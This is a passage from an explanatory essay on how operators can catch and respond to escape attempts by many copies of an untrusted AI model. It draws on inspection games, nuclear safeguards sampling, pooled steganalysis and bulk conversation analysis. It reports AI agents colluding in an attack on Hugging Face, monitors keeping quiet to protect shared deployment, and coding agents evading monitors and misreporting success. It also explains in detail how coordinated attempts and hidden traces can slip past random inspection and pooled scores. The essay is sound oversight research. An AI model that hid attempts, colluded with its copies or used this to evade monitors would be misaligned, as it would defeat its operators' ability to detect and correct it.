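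Sometimes no single organisation has enough information to recognise an attempt. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that signs of an incident may be spread among AI developers, cloud providers and the companies that use a model. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. The two companies connected their investigations on 20 July, when they found they were looking at the same stolen credentials. Operators might also combine weak signals from many instances, but the formula above counts only attempts that someone recognises individually.

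The formula also assumes that the operators have an independent chance of catching the model at each attempt. If all instances use the same strategy and the monitors can't recognise it, the monitors will miss every attempt. Suppose there is a 1 in 6 chance of such a blind spot, and that otherwise the monitors catch 60% of attempts. The average catch probability is still 50%. But if there is a blind spot, nothing stops the model, and it eventually succeeds. This possibility raises the total risk from 2% to about 18%, or to 12% if the model makes only 100 attempts, one at a time. The number of attempts therefore matters again when the operators are unsure whether they can detect a strategy at all.

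### What does one catch reveal about the other instances?

Operators who catch one instance have a reason to stop all of them only if they take the catch as evidence about the shared policy. They may instead blame the input, perhaps because a task was impossible or a tool was broken, then fix the fault and let the other instances continue.

OpenAI's response to the alert on 5 July was similar. Staff fixed weaknesses in the affected system, but the leaders in charge of the response did not yet understand why the agents' communication mattered. The agents were communicating again by 8 July, a day after the evaluations resumed. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), independent investigators also found far more agents than the one or two previously thought to be involved.

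Even if the input plays a part, other instances in the same surroundings may misbehave too, as Anderson warned. Operators should therefore stop at least every instance in a similar situation, or all instances if they can't tell which ones those are.

Catching one model's attempt may also be evidence about other models. In AISI's tests, 17 of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to its most capable models, which was safer than stopping only the model that set off the alert. Finding everything that needs to be stopped can also take time. By 23 July, OpenAI had reported shutting down all work with the model family most involved in the attack, but it found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

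### Will the operators act on it?

The simplest plan is to stop using a model after catching one attempt. Redwood recommends that developers commit to this in advance, because many people with a stake in the model will oppose a shutdown. For example, customers' contracts may penalise a developer for making a model unavailable, so Redwood suggests adding an exception for evidence of an escape attempt.

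Developers may keep using a model after catching it. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* notes that even a responsible developer might do this with a model it knows to be hostile, if that helped to reduce a greater danger from other AI systems. After every catch, the operators would again have to catch an attempt before one succeeds. If *s* and *c* stay at 1% and 50%, the chance of at least one success is 18% if the operators stop at the tenth catch and 50% if they stop at the 35th.

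These figures assume that the operators learn nothing from a catch. In practice, they could fix the weaknesses that the model tried to exploit and use the attempt to train better monitors. In one of Redwood's examples, safeguards catch 99% of attempts and the remaining 1% succeed. If the operators change nothing, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. If each catch halves the success rate of later attempts, that chance falls to 2%. If each catch lowers the rate by only a tenth, the chance is about 9.5%. The operators need time to make these improvements, so they can't use what they learn from one attempt to stop others in the same window.

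A catch can even lower the estimated risk of continuing to use the model. Redwood imagines a developer who starts with a 25% chance that its model is scheming and a 10% chance that a scheming model would escape, for a total risk of 2.5%. A catch makes the developer certain that the model is scheming. But if the catch also shows that the safeguards work well and helps the developer improve them, the chance of escape, and so the total risk, might fall to 2%. Redwood warns, however, that a model might make clumsy attempts on purpose to make the safeguards look better than they are.

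Redwood guesses that continued use after the first catch would add one to five times the risk the developer had already taken. It expects 10 to 1,000 catches to provide enough data to remove most of the danger from escape attempts. No one has tested these estimates on a model that was really trying to escape. Redwood's own minimum policy would require the developer to disclose the catch, halt nearly all use of every model that is at least about as capable, and resume only if independent experts agree that this is the best way to reduce risk. Redwood doubts that AI companies would be this responsible.

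OpenAI did eventually disrupt its own work in response, but only after the harm had become public. It stopped all training and use of the main model involved on 25 July and later put its largest planned training run on hold. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that it also delayed the release of its next model, Astra.

### Deterrence among copies

If catching one attempt ends the deployment for every copy, that risk might deter a model from making an attempt, depending on the copies' goals. Suppose the copies all share a long-term goal, to which a successful attempt would be worth *V* and staying in use would be worth *W*. A single attempt is worthwhile only if *sV* is greater than *cW*. If the chance of success (*s*) is 1% and the chance of being caught (*c*) is 50%, success would have to be worth more than 50 times as much as staying in use.

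A copy that cares only about its own task has no reason to hide its behaviour for the sake of the other copies. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* considers models whose ultimate goal is reward, the score that training uses to reinforce behaviour. An *episode* is the stretch of activity that a reward applies to, often a single task. A copy that wants reward only for its current episode loses nothing if the developer later withdraws the model. One that wants reward for all copies has good reason to hide what it is doing and to cooperate with them. For near-future models that seek reward, the essay tentatively estimates a 55% chance that they care only about the current episode, a 25% chance that they have wider goals and protect them by behaving well in training, and a 20% chance that they have wider goals but don't protect them. These are one author's judgements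 about idealised types, and a real model may be a mixture.

Copies that care only about their own tasks may therefore make many attempts, but they are also easier to catch. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* predicts that developers will notice such models before they become dangerous, partly because the current episode is the models' only chance to get what they want. Copies with a shared goal are likely to make fewer attempts, choose better moments and act together, so deterrence can reduce the number of attempts while making each one more dangerous.

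A shared goal can also make copies less willing to report one another, which matters if operators use some copies of a model to monitor others. *Fitness-Seekers* argues that a monitor that wants only its own reward will probably report misbehaviour, as long as the developers can check its reports. If the monitor wants the model to stay in use, it might keep quiet, because a report could lead the developers to withdraw them both.

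Deterrence may fail suddenly once some copies have acted. If five copies have made attempts, each with a 50% chance of being caught, there is only a 3% chance that the operators have caught none of them. The deployment will probably end soon whatever the next copy does, so holding back would do little to keep the model in use. An attempt is now worthwhile to that copy if success is worth more than about 1.6 times as much as staying in use, instead of 50 times. The copies might all hold back or all act, depending on what each believes the others are doing, like the rival cyber-defence systems described earlier. Deterrence also weakens if the model expects its developer to replace it soon, or to keep using it after catching an attempt.

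The behaviour of OpenAI's agents doesn't fit either type neatly. Most were trying to do well on their own tests, but Greenblatt found that some recruited others to end their own runs for the benefit of the group. There is no evidence that fear of a shutdown deterred them. Anderson knew of no agent that had tried to report or stop the group, although OpenAI's account, published the same day, describes some that refused to take part and a few that tried to stop the transfer of private data.

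A model restrained by deterrence would leave no such record. If operators see no attempts for a year, the model may be harmless, or it may be waiting until an attempt is more likely to succeed or getting caught would have milder consequences. Seeing no attempts is therefore weak evidence about how many the copies would make within a single response window if they decided to act.

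## What does random inspection guarantee against many attempts at once?

The chance of catching an attempt depends partly on whether anyone looks at it. A thorough inspection, such as an expert reading everything an instance did, is too slow and expensive for thousands of instances, so operators have to choose which ones to inspect. An untrusted model may try to guess their choice.

### Why inspectors choose at random

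If an operator inspects every tenth instance, the model can learn the pattern and make all its attempts in the instances that aren't inspected. If the operator instead picks a tenth of the instances at random after they have finished their work, the model can't predict which ones, even if it has learned the exact rate. Every attempt then has a 10% chance of being inspected, whichever instance makes it.

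Game theorists study this problem with *inspection games*, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party follows a rule. The field grew out of work on arms control in the 1960s. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) lists later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) analyses a simple case, ticket inspection on Munich's public transport. Suppose a ticket costs €3, the fine for travelling without one is €60, and checking one passenger costs €6. If inspectors check fewer than 5% of passengers, dodging the fare is cheaper on average than paying it. If they check more than 5%, everyone pays and the inspectors collect no fines. The stable checking rate is therefore 5%, the fare divided by the fine. At that rate, passengers gain nothing by switching between paying and dodging.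 The game is in balance when 10% of them dodge, because the fines then exactly cover the cost of the checks.

Munich's inspectors checked passengers about as often as they should under this model, yet in 1997 the fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. Avenhaus suggests that the checks weren't truly random, because habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time to avoid them. An instance that can tell when someone is inspecting it has the same advantage. Operators can remove that advantage by choosing what to inspect only after the work is done, provided they can hold back the results until then.

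### Spreading inspections over time

In a classic game by Dresher, an inspector spreads a fixed number of inspections over a larger number of periods. The inspectee can count the inspections as they happen and chooses whether and when to commit a single violation.

The smallest version has two days and one inspection. A violation is worth 1 to the inspectee if undetected and −1 if detected. Let *x* be the chance that the inspector uses the inspection on day one. A violation on day one is then worth 1 − 2*x* on average. Waiting is worth *x* on average, because the inspectee can violate safely on day two if the inspection has already happened and otherwise does nothing. The inspector does best by making the two options equally valuable, so 1 − 2*x* = *x* and *x* = 1/3. The inspector therefore usually saves the inspection for day two, because an unused inspection still deters a violation.

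*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends the game to an inspectee who plans several violations, and the game ends the first time the inspectee is caught. The best inspection plan is the same however many violations the inspectee intends and whatever each one is worth. This helps operators of an untrusted model, who don't know how many attempts to expect.

If a catch ends the game but carries no further penalty, the best plan is to choose the inspection periods completely at random. With *N* periods and *m* inspections, an inspectee who needs *D* undetected violations then succeeds with probability

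C(*N* − *D*, *m*) / C(*N*, *m*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Von Stengel's example is a series of thefts of nuclear material that together yield enough for a bomb. With 20 periods and 5 inspections, a thief who needs only one theft succeeds 75% of the time. One who needs five succeeds 19% of the time, and one who needs ten succeeds 1.6% of the time. Random inspection is therefore much better at stopping a plan that needs many successes than one that needs a single success.

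Inspectors also gain from committing to their plan. Inspections take effort and sometimes raise false alarms, so an inspector who believes the inspectee is behaving well has a reason to stop inspecting, which gives the inspectee a reason to start violating. Avenhaus shows that an inspector who credibly announces and follows a sufficiently strict plan can make legal behaviour the inspectee's best response. An operator whose inspections have found nothing for a year will be tempted to cut them, and a model that expects this can wait until then to misbehave.

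### Guarding several targets at once

*Security games* deal with places instead of times. A defender with too few guards to cover every target assigns them at random. An attacker who has watched long enough to learn the probabilities then chooses where to strike. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes two systems built on this model. One places checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport, and the other assigns armed marshals to American flights.

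One example has three targets and one guard. The attacker gains 3 from hitting either of the first two targets if it is unguarded and 1 if it is guarded. The third target is worth 2 unguarded and nothing guarded. If the guard always stands at the first target, the attacker hits the second and gains 3. If the guard splits time evenly between the first two, each is worth 2 on average, the same as the third. No other plan keeps the attacker's average gain to 2.

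If three targets are equally valuable, the best plan is to guard each a third of the time, whether the attacker strikes one target or two at once. A single attack succeeds 67% of the time, while with two simultaneous attacks at least one is certain to succeed. With two attacks, the chance that the guard stops at least one also rises, from 33% to 67%.

In other cases, the best plan against one attack is not the best plan against two. Korzhyk and colleagues give this example, again with one guard.

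| | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's gain, guarded | 2 | 0 |
| Attacker's gain, unguarded | 3 | 1 |
| Defender's loss, guarded | 0 | 0 |
| Defender's loss, unguarded | 1 | 2 |

An attacker with one attack always chooses target 1, because a guarded target 1 is worth more to it than an unguarded target 2, so the defender keeps the guard at target 1 and loses nothing. An attacker with two attacks hits both targets. If the guard stays at target 1, the defender loses 2, but moving it to target 2 would cut the loss to 1. Operators who inspect where a lone instance would most likely make an attempt could make the same mistake when many instances act together.

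It can also matter whether the attacker knows how often each target is guarded. In another of their examples, the defender loses 11 from an attack on one sensitive target, or 10 if it is guarded, and 3 from an attack on either of two ordinary targets, or nothing if it is guarded. The attacker has two attacks. If the attacker knows how often each target is guarded, guarding the sensitive one two-thirds of the time is just enough to send both attacks to the ordinary ones, and the defender loses 5 on average. If the attacker doesn't know, guarding the sensitive target doesn't deter an attack and reduces the loss by only 1, so the defender does better to guard the ordinary ones. The attacker then hits the sensitive target and one ordinary target, and the average loss is 12.5. In a case like this, operators would want the model to know how often they inspect its most dangerous opportunities.

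Several attacks also make the best plan harder to find. For one attack, the defender can find it by gradually adding protection to the most attractive targets until the guards run out. For several attacks, *Security Games with Multiple Attacker Resources* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2011) proves that finding the best plan to commit to is *NP-hard*, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast for every large case. *Security Games* (Korzhyk, 2013) compares the problem to packing a knapsack. Each target needs a certain share of the guards' time before the attacker will go elsewhere, and deterring an attack there prevents a certain loss. The defender has to pick the most valuable set of targets to deter with limited guard time. The problem is easier if the attacker can't observe the plan, and Korzhyk's method then finds a stable pair of plans in a time that grows only with the square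 of the number of targets.

These results assume that losses from separate attacks add up, which is often false for aggregate risk. Under that assumption, only the rate at which the defender guards each target matters. Wang and Shroff (2017), in *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources*, object that most models assume either additive losses or a single attack, and so leave out dependencies between targets. If one success is enough to cause a catastrophe, further successes add no damage. The defender then has to consider which attempts escape inspection together, as well as how often each one does.

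### Separate draws or one shared draw

Suppose 100 instances each make an attempt, operators inspect each instance with probability 90%, and an inspection always recognises and blocks an attempt. On average, ten attempts escape inspection, but the chance that at least one escapes depends on how the operators randomise the inspections.

Inspectors could make a separate random draw for each instance. If each attempt has a 90% chance of being inspected, the chance that all 100 are inspected is 0.9<sup>100</sup>, or about 1 in 38,000, so at least one gets through 99.997% of the time. Inspectors could instead make one draw for the whole group and inspect either everything or nothing. Then nothing gets through 90% of the time, and everything gets through the other 10%. They could also divide the instances into batches and make one draw for each batch.

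| How operators draw | Average number that get through | Chance that at least one gets through | Chance of catching none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately for each instance | 10 | 99.997% | 1 in 10<sup>100</sup> |
| Once for each of 10 batches | 10 | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Once for each of 2 batches | 10 | 19% | 1% |
| Once for the whole group | 10 | 10% | 10% |

The per-instance guarantee is the same in every row because each attempt has a 10% chance of getting through. The shared draw reduces aggregate risk to its minimum, the 10% risk from a single instance. It helps the operators for the same reason a shared coin toss helps a team in a team-maxmin equilibrium, where every member has to be in the right place at the same time.

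If a single success would be catastrophic and all the attempts happen before anyone can respond, the shared draw is far better, because the risk of a success is 10% instead of near certainty. If each success does limited damage that operators can repair, and they mainly want to learn whether the model is working against them, separate draws are better. Separate draws are practically certain to catch at least one attempt, while the shared draw has a 10% chance of catching none.

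The shared draw loses its advantage if attempts come one at a time and the operators stop every instance at the first catch. With separate draws, the first attempt has a 10% chance of getting through, and if the operators catch it, no others follow. Aggregate risk is therefore 10% with either method. But separate draws let through only 0.11 attempts on average before the stop, while the shared draw still lets through an average of ten, because all 100 attempts succeed when it fails. At least for a model that is sure to make many attempts, separate draws are better if the operators respond quickly, and one shared draw is better if they respond slowly.

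A shared draw requires enough staff or computing power to inspect everything at once, and leaves them idle the rest of the time. It also protects only the instances it covers, so if operators make a new draw every day and the model makes attempts every day without ever being stopped, there is a 96% chance that at least one attempt gets through in 30 days. The result of each draw must also stay secret, because a model that learned nobody was inspecting that day's work could make all its attempts at once.

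Batches are a compromise, and a model that can tell which instances share a batch can influence how well they work. It can put all its attempts in one batch to improve the chance that none is caught, or spread them over many batches to improve the chance that at least one succeeds. Operators can limit this by assigning instances to batches at random after the work is finished.

### Detection goals in nuclear safeguards

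The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long used random inspection to check that countries don't divert nuclear material from power plants and other civilian sites to weapons. At many sites, its inspectors can measure only a sample of the items.

If *D* of *N* items are defective and inspectors check *m* of them at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one defective item is

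1 − C(*N* − *D*, *m*) / C(*N*, *m*).

The fraction is the thief's chance of success in von Stengel's game. If 20 of 1,000 instances make an attempt, a random sample of 100 instances will include at least one of the 20 about 88% of the time.

The IAEA works in the other direction. It decides how large a chance of missing every defect it will accept, written β, and uses an approximation to find the sample size:

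*m* = *N*(1 − β<sup>1/*D*</sup>), rounded up.

*Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* reports that the approximate sample size is within three items of the exact one in every case that matters for safeguards. The next table applies both calculations to 1,000 instances.

| Instances that make an attempt | Chance that a sample of 100 includes at least one | Sample needed for a 90% chance |
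|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 900 |
| 2 | 19% | 684 |
| 5 | 41% | 370 |
| 20 | 88% | 109 |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 23 |

Inspectors using the formula don't know whether anyone has diverted anything, so they calculate *D* from the smallest total loss that would matter. The IAEA calls this a *significant quantity*, roughly the amount with which someone might be able to make one nuclear explosive. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a training text from Los Alamos National Laboratory, lists 8 kilograms for plutonium, and 75 kilograms of uranium-235 for the low-enriched uranium that most power plants use.

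Geist gives the example of a power plant with 100 fuel assemblies that each contain 5.2 kilograms of uranium-235. A thief would have to replace at least 15 of them with dummies to collect 75 kilograms, so *D* is 15. The IAEA aims for a 50% chance of detection for this kind of material, and the formula gives a sample of five assemblies. The goal is 90% for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which are much closer to weapons use, and 20% for checking the seals on less sensitive material.

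These goals are a matter of judgement. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group proposed figures in 1977 for the significant quantity, detection time, detection probability and false alarm probability. The group described them as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements, and the agency accepted them on that basis.

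A thief could also take a little material from many items instead of emptying a few. Geist's second example is a store of 200 items that hold about 5 kilograms each, where a thief could obtain 75 kilograms by emptying 15 items or by taking 7.5% from every item. Inspectors can easily recognise an emptied item if they happen to pick one of the 15, but they need a precise measurement to detect a 7.5% loss. For a 50% chance of detection, the IAEA's software divides ten measurements into three kinds. Six only check whether an item contains any nuclear material, three check whether the amount is right to within about 10%, and one is a laboratory analysis accurate to about 1%. If the thief has taken 7.5% from every item, the laboratory analysis should reveal the loss in whichever item the inspectors choose.

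Operators of AI systems could divide their effort in a similar way, quickly reviewing many instances to find blatant attempts and closely studying a few to find small acts of sabotage that many instances share. They would first have to decide how much total harm matters. For flaws inserted into software, that might be the number of flaws that would seriously weaken a product. If one successful attempt is enough, *D* is 1, and the chance of inspecting the instance responsible equals the share of instances inspected, so a 10% sample would miss it 90% of the time.

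### When inspectors look but don't see

Random inspection guarantees that the model can't get more attempts past inspectors, on average, by choosing which instances make them. If 20 of 1,000 instances make an attempt and operators inspect 100 at random, an average of 18 attempts escape inspection. With a predictable sample, all 20 could escape. Randomisation therefore limits the expected loss, but 18 escapes may still be too many, and that average holds only if inspectors recognise every attempt they look at.

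If inspectors have an independent 50% chance of recognising each attempt they inspect, the chance that a sample of 100 instances catches at least one attempt falls from 88% to 64%. If all the instances use one strategy, and there is a 50% chance that inspectors cannot recognise it, the chance falls to 44%. Inspecting all 1,000 instances would raise the 64% to over 99.99%, but the 44% only to 50%. When the instances share a strategy, operators would therefore gain far more from a different kind of inspection than from a larger sample.

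Nuclear inspectors face the same problem because their instruments are imprecise. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* describes a computer model that estimates inspectors' actual probability of detection, given realistic measurement errors and diversions of up to two significant quantities. Operators could run a similar check for known strategies by planting examples of harmful work among the instances they inspect and counting how many the inspectors find.

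Poor recognition also weakens deterrence. In one of Avenhaus's models, there are no false alarms, and every violation succeeds unless the inspector detects it. If inspectors check a random 10% sample and recognise every violation in it, they deter a single violation only if the gain from success is less than a ninth of the loss from being caught. If they recognise only half of the violations they inspect, the gain has to be less than a nineteenth of that loss.

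## Can weak evidence from many instances be added up?

Inspectors who cannot recognise an attempt gain little by looking at more instances one at a time. But an attempt may still leave a faint trace, such as an unusual command or a few more steps than the task needed. Harmless instances do odd things too, so a single trace doesn't prove an attempt, but thousands of traces taken together might show that some instances are making attempts.

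### How small shifts add up

Suppose a monitor gives each instance a suspicion score. The scores of harmless instances are independent and follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An attempt raises an instance's score by 1 on average. About 16% of attempts score above 2, but so do 2.3% of harmless instances. If one instance in a thousand makes an attempt, fewer than 1% of the instances scoring above 2 have made one.

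Operators can instead add up all *n* scores. The variances of independent scores add, so the total has a standard deviation of √*n*. If *k* instances make attempts, and each attempt raises the score by δ, the total rises by

*k*δ/√*n* standard deviations.

For a million instances, √*n* is 1,000. With a δ of 1, 1,000 attempts move the total by one standard deviation and 3,000 move it by three. Operators who act when the total is three standard deviations above its average without attempts will get a false alarm about once in 740 totals. They will notice 1,000 attempts 2.3% of the time, 3,000 attempts half the time and 5,000 attempts 98% of the time.

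| Instances | Attempts that move the total by three standard deviations | Share of instances |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 | 3% |
| 1 million | 3,000 | 0.3% |
| 100 million | 30,000 | 0.03% |

With a hundred times as many instances, operators can detect attempts that are ten times rarer, but ten times as many attempts can go unnoticed. If 1% of attempts succeed, the 1,000 attempts that barely move the total cause ten harms on average. Adding up scores is therefore weak protection when one success is enough to cause the harm. It is more useful against harm that builds up from many small acts, such as slightly poor work by thousands of instances.

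### The square-root law for hidden messages

Steganography means hiding a message inside something innocent, such as a photograph. In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* (2006), Ker imagines a criminal who splits secret data among many pictures on a computer. The police have a detector that estimates how much data a picture hides, but it makes enough mistakes to flag some pictures on anyone's computer, so they have to combine its estimates for the whole collection.

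Ker assumes that every picture can hold the same amount of data, that the criminal chooses pictures at random, and that hidden data shifts the detector's estimate without changing the pattern of its errors. The police only want to know whether any picture contains hidden data, not which ones do.

The criminal's best plan depends on how the police combine the estimates. If they count how many are above zero, the criminal should fill a few pictures completely, because a huge estimate counts no more than a tiny one. If they take the average, it makes no difference how the criminal divides the data. If they use a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well guilt and innocence explain the estimates, the criminal should spread a small message over all the pictures but pack a large one into as few as possible. With all three methods, the amount of data the criminal can hide at a fixed risk grows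 only as the square root of the number of pictures, provided the detector's errors have a finite variance.

In a 2010 lecture, *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, Ker proves the law for a simplified picture of *n* independent bits. Each bit is 1 with probability *u*, or with probability *v* if it carries part of the message, and the message affects *m* bits on average. A long message is easy to detect by counting the ones, because it changes the count by about *m*(*v* − *u*), while chance changes it by about √*n*. If *m*/√*n* grows without limit, the detector's error rates shrink towards zero.

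If *m*/√*n* shrinks towards zero, every possible detector fails. The message changes each bit's probability by (*m*/*n*)(*v* − *u*). The evidence from one bit, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is roughly proportional to the square of that change. The evidence from all *n* bits is therefore roughly proportional to *n* × (*m*/*n*)², or *m*²/*n*, which also shrinks towards zero.

Ker tested the pooling methods on 14,000 photographs, running the detector tens of millions of times. Detection was poor when hidden data filled 1% of the capacity of 10 pictures, 0.3% of 100 pictures or 0.1% of 1,000 pictures, but it improved rapidly with more pictures. Those amounts would completely fill about 0.1, 0.3 and 1 picture, so a hundred times as many pictures hid about ten times as much data. Ker, Pevný and colleagues (2008), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity*, tested three hiding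 methods and four detectors on single images of different sizes, and the results closely followed the law.

The law has exceptions. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) argues that it rests on restrictive assumptions, and that in some mathematical models the hidden amount can grow in proportion to *n* if the hider can imitate innocent material exactly. Ker doubts that anyone knows the statistics of real photographs well enough to do this, but an untrusted model may know very well how its own harmless instances behave. Adding up scores doesn't help if the model's attempts leave no trace in them. How much can be hidden also depends on the material. *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) notes that a uniform picture hides data much less securely than a richly textured one. Similarly, an instance with a long, messy task may have more room to hide an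 attempt than one that fills in a standard form.

### A few strong signals

Adding up scores is a poor way to find a single obvious attempt. If one attempt among a million raises its instance's score by 8, the total moves by only 0.008 standard deviations. That score is easy to spot on its own, because the largest of *n* harmless scores is roughly √(2 ln *n*), which is about 5.3 for a million, and in practice it is usually a little under 5. With 5.3 as the threshold, an attempt that raises the score by 8 exceeds it more than 99% of the time, but one that raises the score by 4 does so only about 10% of the time. The threshold rises slowly with the number of instances, to only 6.4 for a billion.

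Sometimes neither the total nor the largest score reveals much, but there are too many fairly high scores. The statistician John Tukey illustrated the idea with a story about a young psychologist who ran 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level. A senior colleague pointed out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey called this kind of second look *higher criticism*. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, turned it into a test that compares the observed and expected numbers of high scores at many thresholds. If harmless scores pass a threshold with probability α, and a share *F* of all scores pass it, the excess in standard deviations is

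√*n*(*F* − α)/√(α(1 − α)).

The test uses the largest excess at any threshold. In one of their simulations, 1,000 of a million scores are shifted up by 2.04. The average counts are as follows.

| Threshold | Scores above it by chance | Standard deviation of that number | Extra scores from 1,000 attempts | Excess in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 | 500 | 479 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 22,750 | 149 | 492 | 3.3 |
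| 3 | 1,350 | 37 | 166 | 4.5 |
| 3.5 | 233 | 15 | 71 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 32 | 5.6 | 25 | 4.4 |

The plain total rises by only 2.04 standard deviations, and on average fewer than one attempt scores above 5.3. The evidence is strongest at thresholds between 3 and 4, well above the typical score of an attempt, because harmless scores become rare faster than attempts' scores as the threshold rises. Trying many thresholds makes a large excess by chance more likely, but the effect is small. The largest excess among a million harmless scores is typically around 2.3.

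Donoho and Jin also describe a *detection boundary*, the weakest trace that any test can find as *n* grows. They write the number of attempts as *n*<sup>1−β</sup> and the shift in each attempt's score as √(2*r* ln *n*). Every test eventually fails if *r* is below

- β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4;
- (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between 3/4 and 1.

Higher criticism succeeds whenever *r* is above this boundary, and operators can use it without knowing *r* or β. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) derives the same result in a different way. For a million instances, a β of 3/4 corresponds to about 32 attempts. With fewer attempts than that, the largest score is in theory as good a test as higher criticism.

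The boundary is too optimistic for groups of realistic size. For 100 attempts among a million instances, the boundary is a shift of 2.1. With that shift, the attempts would add only about nine scores above 3.5, while the number of harmless scores that high has a standard deviation of 15. Donoho and Jin warn that tests may need enormous samples near the boundary. In one of their examples, even ten billion scores produce an expected excess of only 2.3 standard deviations, below the 2.5 that the search over thresholds typically reaches by chance.

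### What one alarm is worth

A monitor with a false alarm rate of 0.1% produces about 1,000 false alarms among a million harmless instances. If it also catches 90% of attempts and 1,000 instances each make an attempt, nearly half of the alarms are real. If ten instances make an attempt, fewer than 1% of the alarms are real, and if one instance does, about one alarm in 1,100 is real.

Operators can raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but they then miss more attempts. The table assumes that there are 100 attempts among a million instances and that each attempt raises the score by 4.

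| False alarms per million | Threshold | Attempts caught | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.3 | 95% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 82% | 8% |
| 10 | 4.3 | 40% | 80% |
| 1 | 4.8 | 23% | 96% |

Staff who can investigate only ten false alarms per million instances therefore have a 40% chance of catching an attempt, even though the same monitor could catch 95% of attempts.

A lower catch probability matters less if attempts come one at a time and operators stop every instance at the first catch. If 1% of attempts succeed, lowering the catch probability from 82% to 23% raises the total chance of a success from 1.2% to 4.2%. In return, false alarms stop the whole group once per million instances instead of once per thousand. If false alarms are that rare, operators might follow a rule to stop everything at the first alarm.

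### How developers look across conversations

Developers already analyse conversations in bulk, partly to catch people who misuse their models. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind at Anthropic. A model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a model then describes each group for an analyst. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts and found they were working together.

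Grouping can also help reduce false alarms. Clio showed that Anthropic's safety classifiers often wrongly flagged advice on job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. False alarms like these have a common cause, so developers can remove many of them with one correction. But Clio finds only patterns that many conversations share, so Tamkin and colleagues warn that it would miss a single extreme case.

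Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes much larger campaigns. According to Anthropic, the AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which they used to improve their own models. A single prompt could look harmless, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Some accounts also shared payment methods or synchronized their requests.

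Variety made the campaigns harder to detect. Moonshot used several types of account, and one reseller with more than 20,000 accounts mixed the campaigns' requests with those of unrelated customers. Adding nine ordinary requests for every suspicious one makes *n* ten times larger, which, by the square-root rule, cuts the signal-to-noise ratio of the total to about a third of what it was.

Developers also search for misbehaviour by the models themselves. In the search of 481 million transcripts described earlier, Anthropic first looked for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that showed them. A reviewer with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would have flagged about 9,200 of those by mistake, so a search this large needs a far more precise reviewer or further rounds of checks. The four incidents found in the search were fairly strong signals. Each involved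 a single instance, and Anthropic reports that Claude never tried to coordinate with other agents or hide the evidence.

Later results concern less severe behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts cases into four categories, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites and working around access restrictions. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found did very little harm. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real programming sessions and found severe monitor evasion in about 2% of them and severe misrepresentation of success in a similar share.

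These analyses look for behaviour that a reviewer can recognise, or for requests that are similar to each other. They are therefore weak evidence about how well operators could add up faint traces from a model that was trying to hide them.

### When the baseline moves

In a sample of 8,600 sessions, a measured rate of 2% has a margin of sampling error of about 0.3 percentage points. But if reviewers wrongly flagged 1% of sessions, about half of the flagged cases would be false positives, and a larger sample would not reveal the error.

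Ker found the same problem in his own experiments. His detector was almost unbiased on the photographs he used, with an average error of 0.00018. On some other kinds of image the average error was 0.005 or more, which was enough to cause very many false alarms in the pooled tests. A small constant error looks exactly like a little hidden data in every image. The police can remove the error by first adjusting the detector on images of the right kind, but they may not know what kind that is.

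When 3,000 of a million instances make an attempt, the average score rises by only 0.003 standard deviations. A new type of customer or a software update could easily have a larger effect. Suppose operators' estimate of the average harmless score has a standard error of 0.01. Moving the total by three standard deviations then takes about 30,000 attempts instead of 3,000. Among 100 million instances, it takes about 3 million instead of 30,000, so the number of attempts that can go unnoticed now grows in proportion to *n*. A correlation of just 0.0001 between every pair of scores would have the same effect.

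Past scores are a doubtful baseline for an untrusted model. If 1% of its instances have always made attempts, the past average already includes their scores. Scores from a trusted model on the same tasks would be a cleaner comparison, but the two models' scores may differ for many harmless reasons.

### From a suspicious group to a cause

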